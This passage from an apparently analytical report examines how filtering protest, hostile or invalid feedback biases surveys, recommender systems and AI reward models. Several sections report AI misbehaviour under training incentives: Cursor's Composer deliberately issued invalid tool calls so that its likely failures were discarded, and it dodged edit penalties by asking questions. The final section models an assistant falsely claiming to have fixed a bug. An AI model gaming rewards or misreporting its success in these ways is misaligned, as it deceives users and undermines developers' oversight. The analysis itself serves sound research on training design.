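Protesters also differ from other respondents. *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys* (Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff, 2010) combined ten surveys with 22,049 respondents. Older people, people with children at home and people on lower incomes were more likely to protest, while people who knew more about the subject were less likely to. Holding other factors constant, each additional ten years of age raised the probability of protesting by about 1.8 percentage points.

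Survey design seemed to matter more than respondents' age. Respondents were about 12 percentage points less likely to protest when they chose between packages with different features and prices than when they valued a single project. There were only ten surveys, so other differences between them could explain part of this gap. In the later journal version, Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014) warn that simply dropping protesters can bias a survey's estimates and make them impossible to compare with estimates from other surveys.

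People who protest a survey question may still understand it and care about the issue. In *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, Frey and Pirscher (2019) asked 1,335 people how much they would pay for better treatment of farm animals, and asked for their reasons whatever the amount. About 32% of the sample protested, but only a quarter of these protesters said they would pay nothing, so the usual method of asking only non-payers for reasons would have missed most of them. Many protesters had moral reasons, and Frey and Pirscher found no sign that they had misunderstood the question.

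#### What happens to the estimates?

A survey on controlling invasive species in lakes shows how deletion can change a comparison between groups. In *Economic benefits of aquatic invasive species management in freshwater systems*, 16.4% of general residents gave protest answers, against 4.3% of lake association members. The table shows what deleting these answers would do to the share who voted to pay:

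| | General residents | Lake association members | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted yes, all answers | 53.5% | 79.7% | 26.2 points |
| Voted yes, protest answers deleted | 64.0% | 83.3% | 19.3 points |

Deleting the protest votes would raise support in both groups and remove about a quarter of the gap between them. Whether the new figures are more accurate depends on how much the protesters value the lakes, which their votes don't reveal. Halstead, Luloff and Stevens point out in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation* that protesters may value the project more or less than average, so nobody can know in advance which way deleting them will bias the result.

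Excluding protest answers also removes some of the opposition to change. In surveys that ask people to choose between several projects and the status quo, respondents often favour the status quo more than the projects' features would predict. *Choosing not to choose*, a meta-analysis of such surveys, found that this preference was weaker when researchers excluded protest answers.

Some economists try to model the exclusion instead of ignoring it. A selection model uses one equation to predict who will give a usable answer and another to predict the amount they would pay. It also estimates ρ, the correlation between the parts of the two that the equations leave unexplained. If ρ is zero, the deletion causes no bias once the model accounts for respondents' known characteristics. If ρ is positive, people who are unexpectedly willing to answer also tend to give unexpectedly high amounts, so the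 average among those who remain is too high. For people with the same characteristics, the standard version gives

average among those kept = true average + ρ × σ × λ

Here σ is the spread of the unexplained amounts, and λ depends on the share kept. Suppose the true average is $50, σ is $40 and 20% of people protest, which makes λ equal to 0.35. If ρ is 0.5, the people who remain would pay $57 on average and the protesters would pay $22. If ρ is −0.5, those averages are $43 and $78.

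The protesters' amounts are missing, so the researcher has to infer ρ from indirect evidence and assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Strazzera, Genius and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Protest Votes on the Estimates of Willingness to Pay*, applied two versions of the model to data on forest recreation. They report that such models can detect and correct the bias, but one version is hard to compute and the other becomes unreliable when its explanatory variables overlap too much.

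*A Sample Selection Model for Protest Votes in Contingent Valuation Analyses* reports that the margin of error around the estimated correlation is sometimes too wide to show whether there is any bias. The paper still recommends the model over plain deletion because the model's results include this uncertainty. AI developers usually still have the complaints they filtered out, so they are better placed than an economist, who cannot recover an amount from a protest answer.

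Protest answers can also be useful for another purpose. In the study of Japan's Seto Inland Sea, people's reasons for protesting did not help put a price on the sea, but they pointed to problems with how conservation projects were run. Similarly, an angry message about an assistant's subscription fee may be useless for ranking two answers but worth passing to the people who set the fee.

### False answers that create group differences

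Keeping every answer can be worse than deleting some, especially when a survey compares a small group with a large one. Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, examined teenagers who amuse themselves by giving extreme and untrue answers to many questions. A student might falsely claim both to belong to a minority and to use drugs. He looked for students who gave several rare answers to unrelated questions. Excluding those students shrank some of the apparent differences between sexual minorities and other students.

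A few joking respondents can create a false difference between groups, as an invented example shows. In a school survey of 10,000 students, 200 are adopted, and 10% of students use drugs whether or not they are adopted. Another 98 students, about 1% of the sample, falsely claim to be adopted and to use drugs. The survey now has 298 "adopted" students, of whom 118 (40%) report drug use, compared with 10% of the others. Removing the 98 jokers eliminates the difference.

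Trolls could have the same effect on preference data by targeting a rare type of answer. A few dozen false complaints would barely affect the overall satisfaction rate, but they could make up most of the feedback on, say, answers to medical questions in Welsh.

Opt-in polls, which let people sign up instead of selecting them at random, can attract false answers. In a 2022 experiment, the Pew Research Center asked respondents in one such poll whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Yes was the answer from 12% of adults under 30 and 24% of Hispanic adults. The true share is close to zero in both groups.

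People who give bogus answers may also lie about their age and ethnicity, so these figures do not show that young or Hispanic people lie more often. This also makes group bias in a filter harder to detect, because a low keep rate for a group could mean that the filter misclassifies real members' speech, or that many of the people it removes only claimed to be members.

Common checks catch few bogus respondents. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), Pew found that 84% of them passed an attention check and 87% passed a check for speed. Many also approved of whatever the pollster asked about, so their answers leaned in one direction. In preference data, the equivalent would be false praise, which a filter for hostile feedback would keep.

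### AI-generated survey answers

Language models now make attention checks much less useful. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, at about five cents per survey. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

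Real respondents also use language models to write their answers. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of participants from the research platform Prolific had used one for open-ended questions. The generated answers were more alike and more positive than answers that people wrote before ChatGPT.

A filter based on tone and effort would tend to favour AI-generated text, which is polite, reasonably long and free of spelling mistakes, and may reject a tired person's "no, still wrong". Paid annotators could cause the same problem by pasting both answers into a chatbot and submitting its choice. The reward model would then learn the chatbot's preferences, and a stricter attention check would remove more human responses than chatbot responses.

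### When did dropping people improve the estimate?

Researchers can tell whether an exclusion helped only if they know the true answers, which they rarely do in opinion surveys. They can check answers about voting because election officials record who voted and by what method. In another study in the thesis, Li and Alvarez emailed 531,777 registered voters in Orange County, California, after the November 2018 election and compared 6,952 completed surveys with the official records.

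Fifteen percent of respondents failed a simple attention check, and 45% failed a harder one with a hidden instruction. Unlike in the earlier Californian survey, older people were more likely to fail. People who failed either check gave less accurate answers about whether they had voted, but most of their answers were still correct. For the 2018 primary, 18.4% of those who failed the simple check misreported whether they had voted, compared with 12.9% of those who passed.

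Dropping the people who failed had opposite effects on two questions in the same survey:

| | Whether people voted | Whether voters used the mail |
|---|---|---|
| Were those who failed less accurate? | Yes | Yes, slightly |
| Did they really behave differently? | Yes, they voted less | No |
| Effect of dropping them on bias | No reduction | Reduction in five of six elections |
| Effect on random error | Increase | Increase |

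A short calculation explains the difference. Let f be the share of people who fail the check, and b the amount by which those who pass overstate their voting. Let E be the extra overstatement among those who fail, and G the real gap in voting between the two groups. Then

bias with everyone included = b + f × E

bias after dropping those who fail = b + f × G

When all these quantities are positive, dropping people reduces the bias only if their extra error, E, is larger than the real difference between them and everyone else, G. In the 2018 primary, people who failed the simple check were 8.0 percentage points less likely to have voted, so G was 8.0. E was about 5.5 if every misreport was a false claim to have voted, and probably smaller if some people had forgotten that they voted. Dropping them therefore made the estimate slightly worse. For voting by mail, G was close to zero, so even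 a small E was enough to justify dropping them.

The same condition explains why removing mischievous students can help so much. Their false answers make E very large, and nothing suggests that their true answers would be unusual enough to offset it. Economists still disagree about whether to delete protest answers because they usually know neither E nor G for those answers.

For hostile feedback, E would be how much more often angry users misjudge an answer in one direction than calm users do, and G would be the real difference between the two groups' preferences. No published study seems to have measured E. If angry users judge answers as accurately as calm users, E is zero, and removing them adds bias whenever the two groups' preferences differ.

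## What do recommender systems and review sites show?

Recommender systems use ratings to choose which songs, videos or products to show each user. Typical datasets have ratings for only 1% to 5% of possible user-item pairs, according to Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*. The other ratings are not missing at random, because people mostly try things they expect to like, and their opinion of something affects whether they rate it.

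The ratings people leave tend to be high. When YouTube used star ratings, about 90% were five stars. Viewers may have loved nearly everything they watched, or they may have seldom rated what they disliked, and nobody could tell which from the ratings alone. Researchers at one music service answered this question for their own users by asking them to rate songs the users had not chosen.

### The Yahoo music experiment

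LaunchCast was Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and the service used their ratings to decide what to play next. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues describe a study of 35,786 listeners who joined through a link in the player in August and September 2006. Most of the analysis covers 5,400 of these listeners who had already rated at least ten songs.

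Each participant first said how often they rated songs they loved, hated or felt neutral about. They then rated ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had given during ordinary listening.

Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. In about 1,700 cases, a participant had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well, so the difference did not arise because people rated more strictly in the study.

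With both sets of ratings, the researchers could estimate the chance that an opinion ends up in the database, which works like a keep rate. They divided the share of all user–song pairs that had, say, a five-star rating in the database by the share of random ratings that were five stars. If those shares were 2.25% and 10%, the chance would be 22.5%. The table sets the actual estimates beside the survey answers, matching the five opinions to the five star ratings:

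| Opinion of a song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that the rating is in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 77.6% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2 stars) | 64.2% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3 stars) | 36.5% | 2.7% |
| Like (4 stars) | 72.6% | 6.3% |
| Love (5 stars) | 93.9% | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was 16 times as likely to be on record as a one-star opinion. If half of all listeners loved a song and half hated it, 94% of its one- and five-star ratings in the database would be five stars.

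Most listeners said they usually rated songs they hated, yet very few of those ratings existed. They probably rarely heard such songs, though they may instead have overestimated how often they rated them. Rating was their only way to control the station, so they had a strong reason to rate both songs they loved and songs they hated, and the service then played more of what they loved and less of what they hated. Similarly, a user who gets two bad answers about tax from an assistant may stop asking about tax, so the complaints they would have made could be missing from the data even before any filtering.

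The study chose songs at random, but its listeners were volunteers who already rated songs. People who never rate anything might have different tastes.

### How the missing ratings affected predictions

Marlin and colleagues trained two models on about 218,000 ordinary ratings from 10,000 listeners and used them to predict 50,000 ratings of random songs. Both models grouped listeners with similar tastes. One ignored why ratings were missing, and its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. The other used the estimated chances in the table, and its predictions were off by 0.71 stars, 41% less.

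The better model relied on estimates of a rating's chance of appearing, which the researchers had made from only 4,000 random ratings by 400 other participants. When the model had to learn these chances itself, with the estimates as a guide, it still beat the model that ignored the problem but did not come close to 0.71. It tended to infer that nearly every missing rating was two stars. A small random sample therefore helped more than a large amount of modelling, and later methods that reweight ratings by their chance of appearing need the same kind of information.

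The experiment also shows that the wrong test data can hide the damage. In a follow-up, Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, tested models on random songs and on songs that listeners had chosen themselves:

| Test songs | Better at predicting ratings | Better at ranking songs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the listener | Model that ignored the missing ratings | No difference |
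| Chosen at random | Models that accounted for them | Models that accounted for them |

A company that tested only on ordinary ratings would have picked the worse model for recommending unfamiliar songs. Marlin and colleagues describe an extreme case in which only five-star ratings remain in the data. A model trained on them predicts five stars for everything and makes no errors on a test set drawn from the same ratings, even if users would give every other item one star.

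This lesson applies to reward models because developers often split one filtered dataset into training and test sets. Nie and colleagues' experiment with dropping disputed pairs is limited in this way, because its test set contained none either.

A filter whose keep rate depends only on the verdict preserves the order of two answers when verdicts have two values, but it can change the order when they have more. Suppose half of listeners give song A five stars and half give it one star, while everyone gives song B four stars. The true averages are 3.0 for A and 4.0 for B. Applying the chances in the table to both songs raises A's average to 4.8 and leaves B's at 4.0, so A moves ahead. A reward model trained to predict average star ratings could make this mistake even if the filter treats every type of answer alike. A model trained on choices between two answers would not, which supports the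 usual practice of reducing ratings to choices.

### Do dislike buttons change anything?

Many services also let users say what they don't want, but few users do so often. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) shows that 60% of 7,601 users of a video service had reported at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw, and 96% had reported at most one in 100. The reporting options took several clicks to reach, and many users probably skipped videos they disliked instead.

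Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The participants reported that people seldom use controls such as "see less like this", but that the resulting signals correlate well with other measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues also warn of selection bias, since some people use the controls far more than others.

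Some platforms avoid part of this bias by asking randomly chosen users about randomly chosen items, for example whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys. The responses are too sparse to cover every post, so platforms train models to predict the answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

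*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used automated accounts that imitated users to test whether YouTube's controls work. Each account watched videos on one topic until the topic filled more of its homepage, then repeatedly used one method to try to remove it. The methods included disliking videos, deleting them from the watch history, and clicking "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel". "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average.

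None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video, but watching videos on the topic had barely changed those recommendations in the first place. In an accompanying survey, 44% of participants did not know the "Not interested" button existed. YouTube can act on negative feedback, but it receives that feedback mostly from people who know how to give it.

#### What does a dislike mean?

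In tests reported in *DualSpectralCF* (2026), recommenders did best when they ignored a dislike or counted it as up to half a like. Each recommender gave a liked item a value of +1, an unrated item 0 and a disliked item −γ, then spread these values to similar items. If dislikes were evidence against similar items, a positive γ should work best, but the best γ was always zero or negative across five datasets and three underlying systems.

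The paper's explanation is that someone who gives a horror film one star disliked that film but still showed an interest in horror by choosing to watch it. Similarly, a user who swears at an assistant's faulty answer about tax presumably still wants help with tax.

This ambiguity matters less for reward models that learn from comparisons. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so the user's interest in the topic is the same for both and the preference reflects the answers themselves. A system that chose which topics an assistant should bring up would have the same ambiguity as a recommender system.

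Standard metrics also make recommenders look better at handling dislikes than they are. Kim, Hwang and Park (2026), in *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, found that recent recommenders designed to learn from negative feedback made little use of it when ranking items. The systems' internal representations contained the information, but the formula that produced the final scores could not use it. Nobody had noticed because the usual metrics give zero credit both for recommending something the user hated and for recommending something the user has never seen. These metrics add no penalty for repeating a known mistake, so a finding that dislikes are useless is hard to interpret.

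Kim and colleagues propose metrics that do account for the difference. Adding a corresponding term to the training objective made a system respond to dislikes without making its recommendations less relevant. A developer who deletes complaints from both the training and evaluation sets of preference data has a similar problem, because no remaining measure could show what was lost.

Acting on a dislike can also cut off later feedback. *CoNRec* (2026) notes that current systems typically remove a disliked item for good, so the user cannot react to it again. There is then no later feedback to show that the click was a mistake or that the user's taste has changed. Filtering out complaints about an assistant has the opposite effect. The reward model never learns to penalise the bad answers, so the assistant keeps giving them and users keep complaining. These complaints give the developer many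 chances to notice the problem, unless the filter removes them too.

### Facebook's "angry" reaction

Facebook is a large-scale example of a company that stopped using an angry signal. Its users can respond to a post with a like or with one of several emoji reactions, including an angry face. In January 2018 Facebook introduced a measure called "meaningful social interactions" to help rank posts in each user's feed. According to internal documents described by Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a like was worth one point, any emoji reaction was worth five, and a comment with at least five distinct words or word fragments was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for how close the two people were.

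An angry face therefore helped a post five times as much as a like did. Facebook counted anger as engagement because it reasoned that a reaction took more effort than a like and showed a stronger emotional response. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they didn't like. People who followed this advice were shown more of the kind of posts they wanted to see less of.

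Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight in stages, and the reports differ on one of them. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, the weight fell to four points in 2018, but Metz describes a December 2019 note in which all reactions still had the same weight. Both accounts can be true only if every reaction had fallen to four points. The angry emoji was down to 1.5 points in 2020, and an internal post on 15 September announced that it would fall to zero around 1 October.

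An invented pair of posts shows what these changes could do. One post gets 100 likes and 100 angry faces, and the other gets 300 likes. The last row is hypothetical, since none of these reports describes Facebook using a negative weight:

| Points for an angry face | Divisive post | Agreeable post |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 300 |
| 4 | 500 | 300 |
| 1.5 | 250 | 300 |
| 0 | 100 | 300 |
| −1 | 0 | 300 |

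In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry-face reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. After the weight on angry-face reactions reached zero, they found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while activity on the site did not change. These findings come from internal documents that the Washington Post obtained and Nieman Lab (2021) summarised.

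The angry face alone may not explain the improvement. According to Metz, the October changes also adjusted other reactions and filtered out low-effort feedback by no longer counting "bad interactions", such as deleted comments and single-character comments. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that a few months earlier, Facebook had also stopped boosting posts about politics and health based on how far people were likely to reshare them.

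The team chose zero partly for non-statistical reasons. They had also considered 0.5, and a planning document records that they asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public.

#### Deleting a signal that had the wrong sign

The direction of the effect of ignoring hostile feedback depends on how the system was using it, so the Facebook case doesn't strongly support removing such feedback from preference data. Facebook counted anger in a post's favour, so ignoring it lowered the ranking of posts that made people angry. In preference data, a complaint already counts against the answer, so ignoring it raises the score of answers that make people angry. This is closer to Facebook's ranking before the change than after it.

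An AI developer could still repeat Facebook's original mistake by rewarding engagement. Nie and colleagues select training answers by predicting whether the user will continue the conversation. This carries the same risk, since a user who sends four furious corrections has continued the conversation. The faulty answer that provoked them may look like a success unless the developer reads the messages or another signal outweighs this one.

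The target of a user's anger is also usually harder to identify on a news feed than in a chat. An angry-face reaction to a report about a polluted river may be aimed at the polluter, the newspaper or the person who shared the story, and only some of the readers who react this way want fewer such reports. In a chat, "this is garbage" usually refers to the assistant's last answer, although a programmer may be complaining about a compiler.

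Publishers soon adapted to the scoring. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook in 2018 that divisive posts were spreading best, citing a BuzzFeed post about white people with 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed for writing it. Hagey and Horwitz also quote an internal report in which a Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Reinforcement learning can have a comparable effect on an assistant, so a wrong weight on one signal can change the answers as well as their ranking.

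The effect of such changes on user activity can also reverse over time, so a short test may mislead developers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was slightly more active than other users, but after two years it was less active. The terms against clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the largest effects.

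### Review bombs on Steam

Steam, Valve's online game shop, is the largest example here of a site that removes angry reviews from a public score. Each game's score is based on players' reviews. Players sometimes organise a review bomb, in which many of them post reviews within a short time to lower a game's score.

In 2019 Valve began to exclude some of these reviews. GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores* gives the company's test for "off-topic": the reviews focus on something Valve considers unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game. The process, as PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs* describes it, has several steps:

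- Software detects unusual review activity and alerts a team at Valve.
- The team investigates and decides whether the activity is an off-topic review bomb.
- If it is, the team marks the period it covers and notifies the game's developer.
- Steam leaves every review from that period out of the score.

The human check seems to matter a great deal. Gamereactor reports that when Valve ran the tool on all existing reviews, off-topic bombs made up only a small part of the unusual activity it found. An automatic rule that deleted every surge would mostly have deleted reviews that weren't part of off-topic bombs, perhaps including justified complaints about a broken update.

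#### Sincere reviews in the excluded period

Steam excludes whole periods rather than individual reviews, so it also drops reviews by people who had nothing to do with the review bomb. Valve acknowledged this but argued, as quoted by GameSpot, that review bombs tend to be "temporary distortions", so the score should remain accurate without those reviews.

For established games, Valve's method of excluding all reviews posted during a campaign introduces little error. Suppose a game has 10,000 reviews, 80% of them positive. In one week, 2,000 campaigners post negative reviews and 200 ordinary buyers post sincere ones, only 60 of which are positive because an update has slowed the game down. Counting every review lowers the score to 66%. Without the campaigners it should be 79%, and excluding the whole week gives 80%, so Valve's method is off by one percentage point.

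A new game with only 200 earlier reviews, also 80% positive, should score 55% without the campaigners, but excluding the week still gives it 80%. Valve's method works well when the excluded period contains a small share of the sincere reviews, or when the sincere reviews in it resemble the others. Both conditions are most likely to fail when the update that provokes the campaign also damages the game.

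The same calculation applies to a developer who discards a day of feedback because trolls were active. The developer loses little evidence about common requests, but could lose most of the evidence about a feature released that morning.

#### Complaints about copy protection

Valve's most debatable decision was to treat review bombs about digital rights management (DRM) and changes to licence agreements as off-topic. DRM is the copy protection built into some games. Valve said it had "long debates" about the decision and recognised that some players care about these issues. According to Kotaku, it reasoned that the "general" Steam player doesn't care as much, so the score is more accurate without these reviews.

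These reviewers need not be trolls. Copy protection can affect whether a buyer enjoys a game, or can play it at all without an internet connection. If it spoils a game for one buyer in ten, a score that leaves out those buyers' complaints will mislead others like them, even though it suits everyone else. Valve chose to have the score measure the typical buyer's satisfaction.

Steam softened the effect by keeping the excluded reviews on the site. The game's page shows that Steam has left reviews out of the score, and a graph marks the affected period. Players can also choose to include off-topic reviews in every score they see, as Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* explains.

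Users of an AI assistant have no such box. The developer has already trained the reward model on the filtered feedback, and users cannot see which complaints were left out. The model also usually gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. The developer could copy other parts of Steam's approach by storing the excluded records with the reason for each exclusion, and by training a second reward model on data that includes them.

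Steam also faces campaigns that can frighten a publisher because shoppers see the score fall within days. The public doesn't see feedback sent privately to an AI company, so an angry crowd has less reason to organise around it. Valve's reasons for mass exclusion are therefore weaker here, although a troll who wants to change the model's behaviour doesn't need an audience.

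## What happened when models were trained on filtered feedback?

No published experiment appears to have compared reward models trained on the same feedback with and without its hostile messages. The closest is a test in *WildReward*, which changed how a few hundred complaints entered the training data. Several companies have also discarded certain records or trained on only one kind of reaction, and described what their models learned.

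### 572 complaints about refusals

For *WildReward*, researchers at Tsinghua University used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort users' replies to answers in WildChat into five grades, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral grade, which left about 186,000 labelled answers, and trained reward models to predict the other four grades. Based on their counts, about 130,000 of the labels are negative.

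The researchers had the language model review the negative feedback to catch complaints about justified refusals. The model checked whether the assistant had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. This fixed about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset.

The researchers then trained their smaller reward model, which has four billion parameters, without the review. They compared the two versions on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher:

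| Type of test | Accuracy with the review | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive request, better answer refuses | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless request, better answer helps | 72.0% | 97.0% |
| Chat | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Code | 65.8% | 64.8% |

The researchers emphasise the first row and conclude that leaving out the review badly degrades the model. They do not discuss the second row, where the model did 25 points worse with the review.

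The review raised the reward model's scores for refusals in general, and both rows mostly reflect this change. The worse answer to a harmless request is presumably a needless refusal, so both tests compare refusing with helping. With the review, the reward model preferred the refusal in 90.4% of pairs for sensitive requests, up from 28.5%, and in 28% of pairs for harmless ones, up from 3%. These increases are similar on the log-odds scale (3.2 and 2.5), so the review improved the model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart only a little. A model that had only become better at recognising dangerous requests would have shown no increase for harmless ones.

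If helping with a dangerous request is as bad as a needless refusal, the review reduces total harm only when more than 29% of requests are sensitive. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 4%.

Changing 0.3% of the records could matter this much because those records concerned refusals, a rare type of answer. If refusals made up 1% of the labelled answers, which is more than Liu and colleagues found in WildChat, the 572 records would be almost a third of all the feedback on refusals. Accuracy on chat, mathematics and code moved by a point or less, as expected from a change limited to refusals.

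#### Did the researchers change the labels or delete the records?

The researchers don't make clear whether the review changed labels. They call it a correction and write that omitting it leaves valid refusals with negative labels, which suggests that it did. But they also describe the comparison as training without "the corresponding data". The appendix includes the prompt for reviewing refusals, but no explanation of what happened to a record afterwards.

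The experiment tested relabelling if the researchers turned the 572 complaints into praise, or filtering if they deleted them. Either way, they reviewed complaints but not compliments, so a user's thanks for dangerous instructions would have stayed in the data as praise.

The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because the researchers report one result per version and no margin of error. The results also differed depending on whether the pipeline included another step, which relabelled about 12,000 neutral messages as positive when a similar message nearby expressed approval. Without that step, the review raised accuracy on sensitive requests by 29 points, from 39.7% to 68.3%, and lowered it on harmless ones from 95.5% to 77.5%. With the step, accuracy moved in the same directions, but the gain on sensitive requests was 62 points.

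The labels mix users' verdicts with the language model's own, because the prompt allowed the model to judge an answer's quality itself when a message was unclear. The review tested whether a complaint was justified, regardless of its tone, so the experiment cannot show the effect of filtering out swearing.

#### Does training on complaints improve an assistant?

*WildReward* provides evidence on whether complaints in bulk are useful for training, which the disagreement between Liu and colleagues and Don-Yehiya and colleagues left open. The researchers used their reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama wrote eight answers to each request, and the training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the answers.

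Complaints may be more useful for judging answers than for guiding rewrites. Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used complaints to guide rewrites, but the two projects are hard to compare because they used different models and tests.

The reward model also predicted real users' satisfaction better than conventional reward models did on 948 held-out answers. But the researchers had removed complaints they judged to be matters of personal preference, so this test can't show how well the model learned users' tastes.

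### More users for the same amount of data

The researchers also tested whether the number of people supplying the feedback matters. They built two series of datasets with equal numbers of records, one drawing on ten times as many users as the other. At every size, the reward model trained on feedback from more users did better on RM-Bench.

A developer who bans suspicious users can replace the lost records by collecting more feedback from everyone else, but the data will still come from fewer users. In *WildReward*'s comparison, a dataset with the same number of records from fewer users produced a worse reward model.

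Differences in how heavily people use the assistant could also explain the result. Filling a dataset of the same size from a tenth of the users required about ten times as many records per person, so the smaller group may have consisted of unusually heavy users. Their feedback could be less useful because they use the assistant differently. RM-Bench also has fixed correct answers, so a higher score doesn't show that the reward model represents more people's preferences.

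### Broken tool calls at Cursor

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes how a filter led a model to learn to get its own failures discarded. Cursor makes a code editor, and Composer is its programming model. Cursor releases a version of Composer, turns users' reactions into rewards and trains the next version on them. It can repeat this cycle about every five hours.

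Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, which seem to reveal little about the quality of Composer's programming. Composer then learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

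Suppose Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The average value of an attempt is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

An example with a broken call is discarded, so it is worth 0. With these rewards, that is more than an honest attempt is worth on any task where Composer has less than a 50% chance of success. Once a broken call counts as −1, an attempt with a 20% chance of success is worth 0.4 more.

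Training can encourage a behaviour even when examples of it are missing from the data. Each recorded failure makes that kind of attempt less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, other actions become more likely. These included broken calls, which training never made less likely.

Many training methods subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward, which can extend the incentive for broken calls to easier tasks. If Composer completes 80% of its tasks, its average reward is 0.6. An attempt with a 70% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.4, or −0.2 after the subtraction, while a discarded example contributes nothing. Training would then favor a broken call over a real attempt on any task that is harder than average. Methods that compare several attempts at the same task largely avoid this problem, because they subtract the average for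 that task. Jackson and colleagues do not say which method Cursor used.

Cursor also describes a related problem that did not involve a filter. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. The number of edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

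Jackson and colleagues don't report how often Composer deliberately issued broken calls, and nobody outside Cursor can check the account. Still, the explanation fits the arithmetic, and the remedy directly targeted the suspected cause. Training on users' reactions also helped overall. In a live test, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages to the improved Composer 1.5.

### Answers that run past the length limit

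Published research on reasoning models includes a similar choice. Developers limit the length of answers during training, and they can either count an answer cut off at the limit as a failure or discard it.

One good reason to discard feedback on cut-off answers is that it can penalize sound reasoning that might have reached the right answer with a little more room. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, warns that badly designed penalties for these answers add noise to the reward and can seriously disrupt training. Its solution is a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the length limit.

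If excluding cut-off answers from training gives models an incentive to produce them, answers should grow towards the length limit. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports this pattern in programming models. The more cut-off answers the researchers excluded, the faster answers lengthened and the closer they came to the limit. Excluding 30% of cut-off answers sped up this growth almost as much as excluding all of them. Heavy exclusion also made performance rise quickly at first and then decline.

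Other results do not fit the simple prediction. In *Part I* (2025), discarding cut-off answers made answers longer when the limit was 20,000 tokens (word fragments) but shorter when it was 8,000. At the higher limit, many cut-off answers were repetitive or would never have ended, so the filter mostly prevented bad answers from being penalized.

The best way to handle cut-off answers may also change during training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that discarding them stabilised training, but that penalising them in the final stage gave shorter answers and better results, especially on programming. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also favours penalties, which made answers more concise without limiting later progress.

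Discarding data can also leave too little to train on. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good answers were long and hit the length limit. The filter removed most of each batch, leaving too few attempts to compare, and progress stopped. The training loss didn't show why. Raising the limit so that the good answers could finish fixed the problem.

These experiments mainly used automatic checks of mathematics and code rather than users' reactions. They show that discarding failures can change a model's behaviour, which makes Cursor's account more credible. They also show that the change depends on which answers the filter removes.

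### Could an enraging answer cost less than a disappointing one?

A hostility filter could create the same kind of incentive. Suppose an assistant has failed to fix a bug. It can admit this, which disappoints the user, or falsely claim success, which enrages the user once the program crashes. Assume every user complains, and the filter keeps 90% of complaints from disappointed users and 30% of those from enraged users, as in the earlier example of answer types M and E.

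| What the assistant does after failing | Complaints kept | Average reward if a kept complaint counts as −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the failure | 90% | −0.9 |
| Falsely claims success | 30% | −0.3 |

Training would favour the false claim, because its penalty is a third as large. Any thanks from users who believed the claim would widen the difference.

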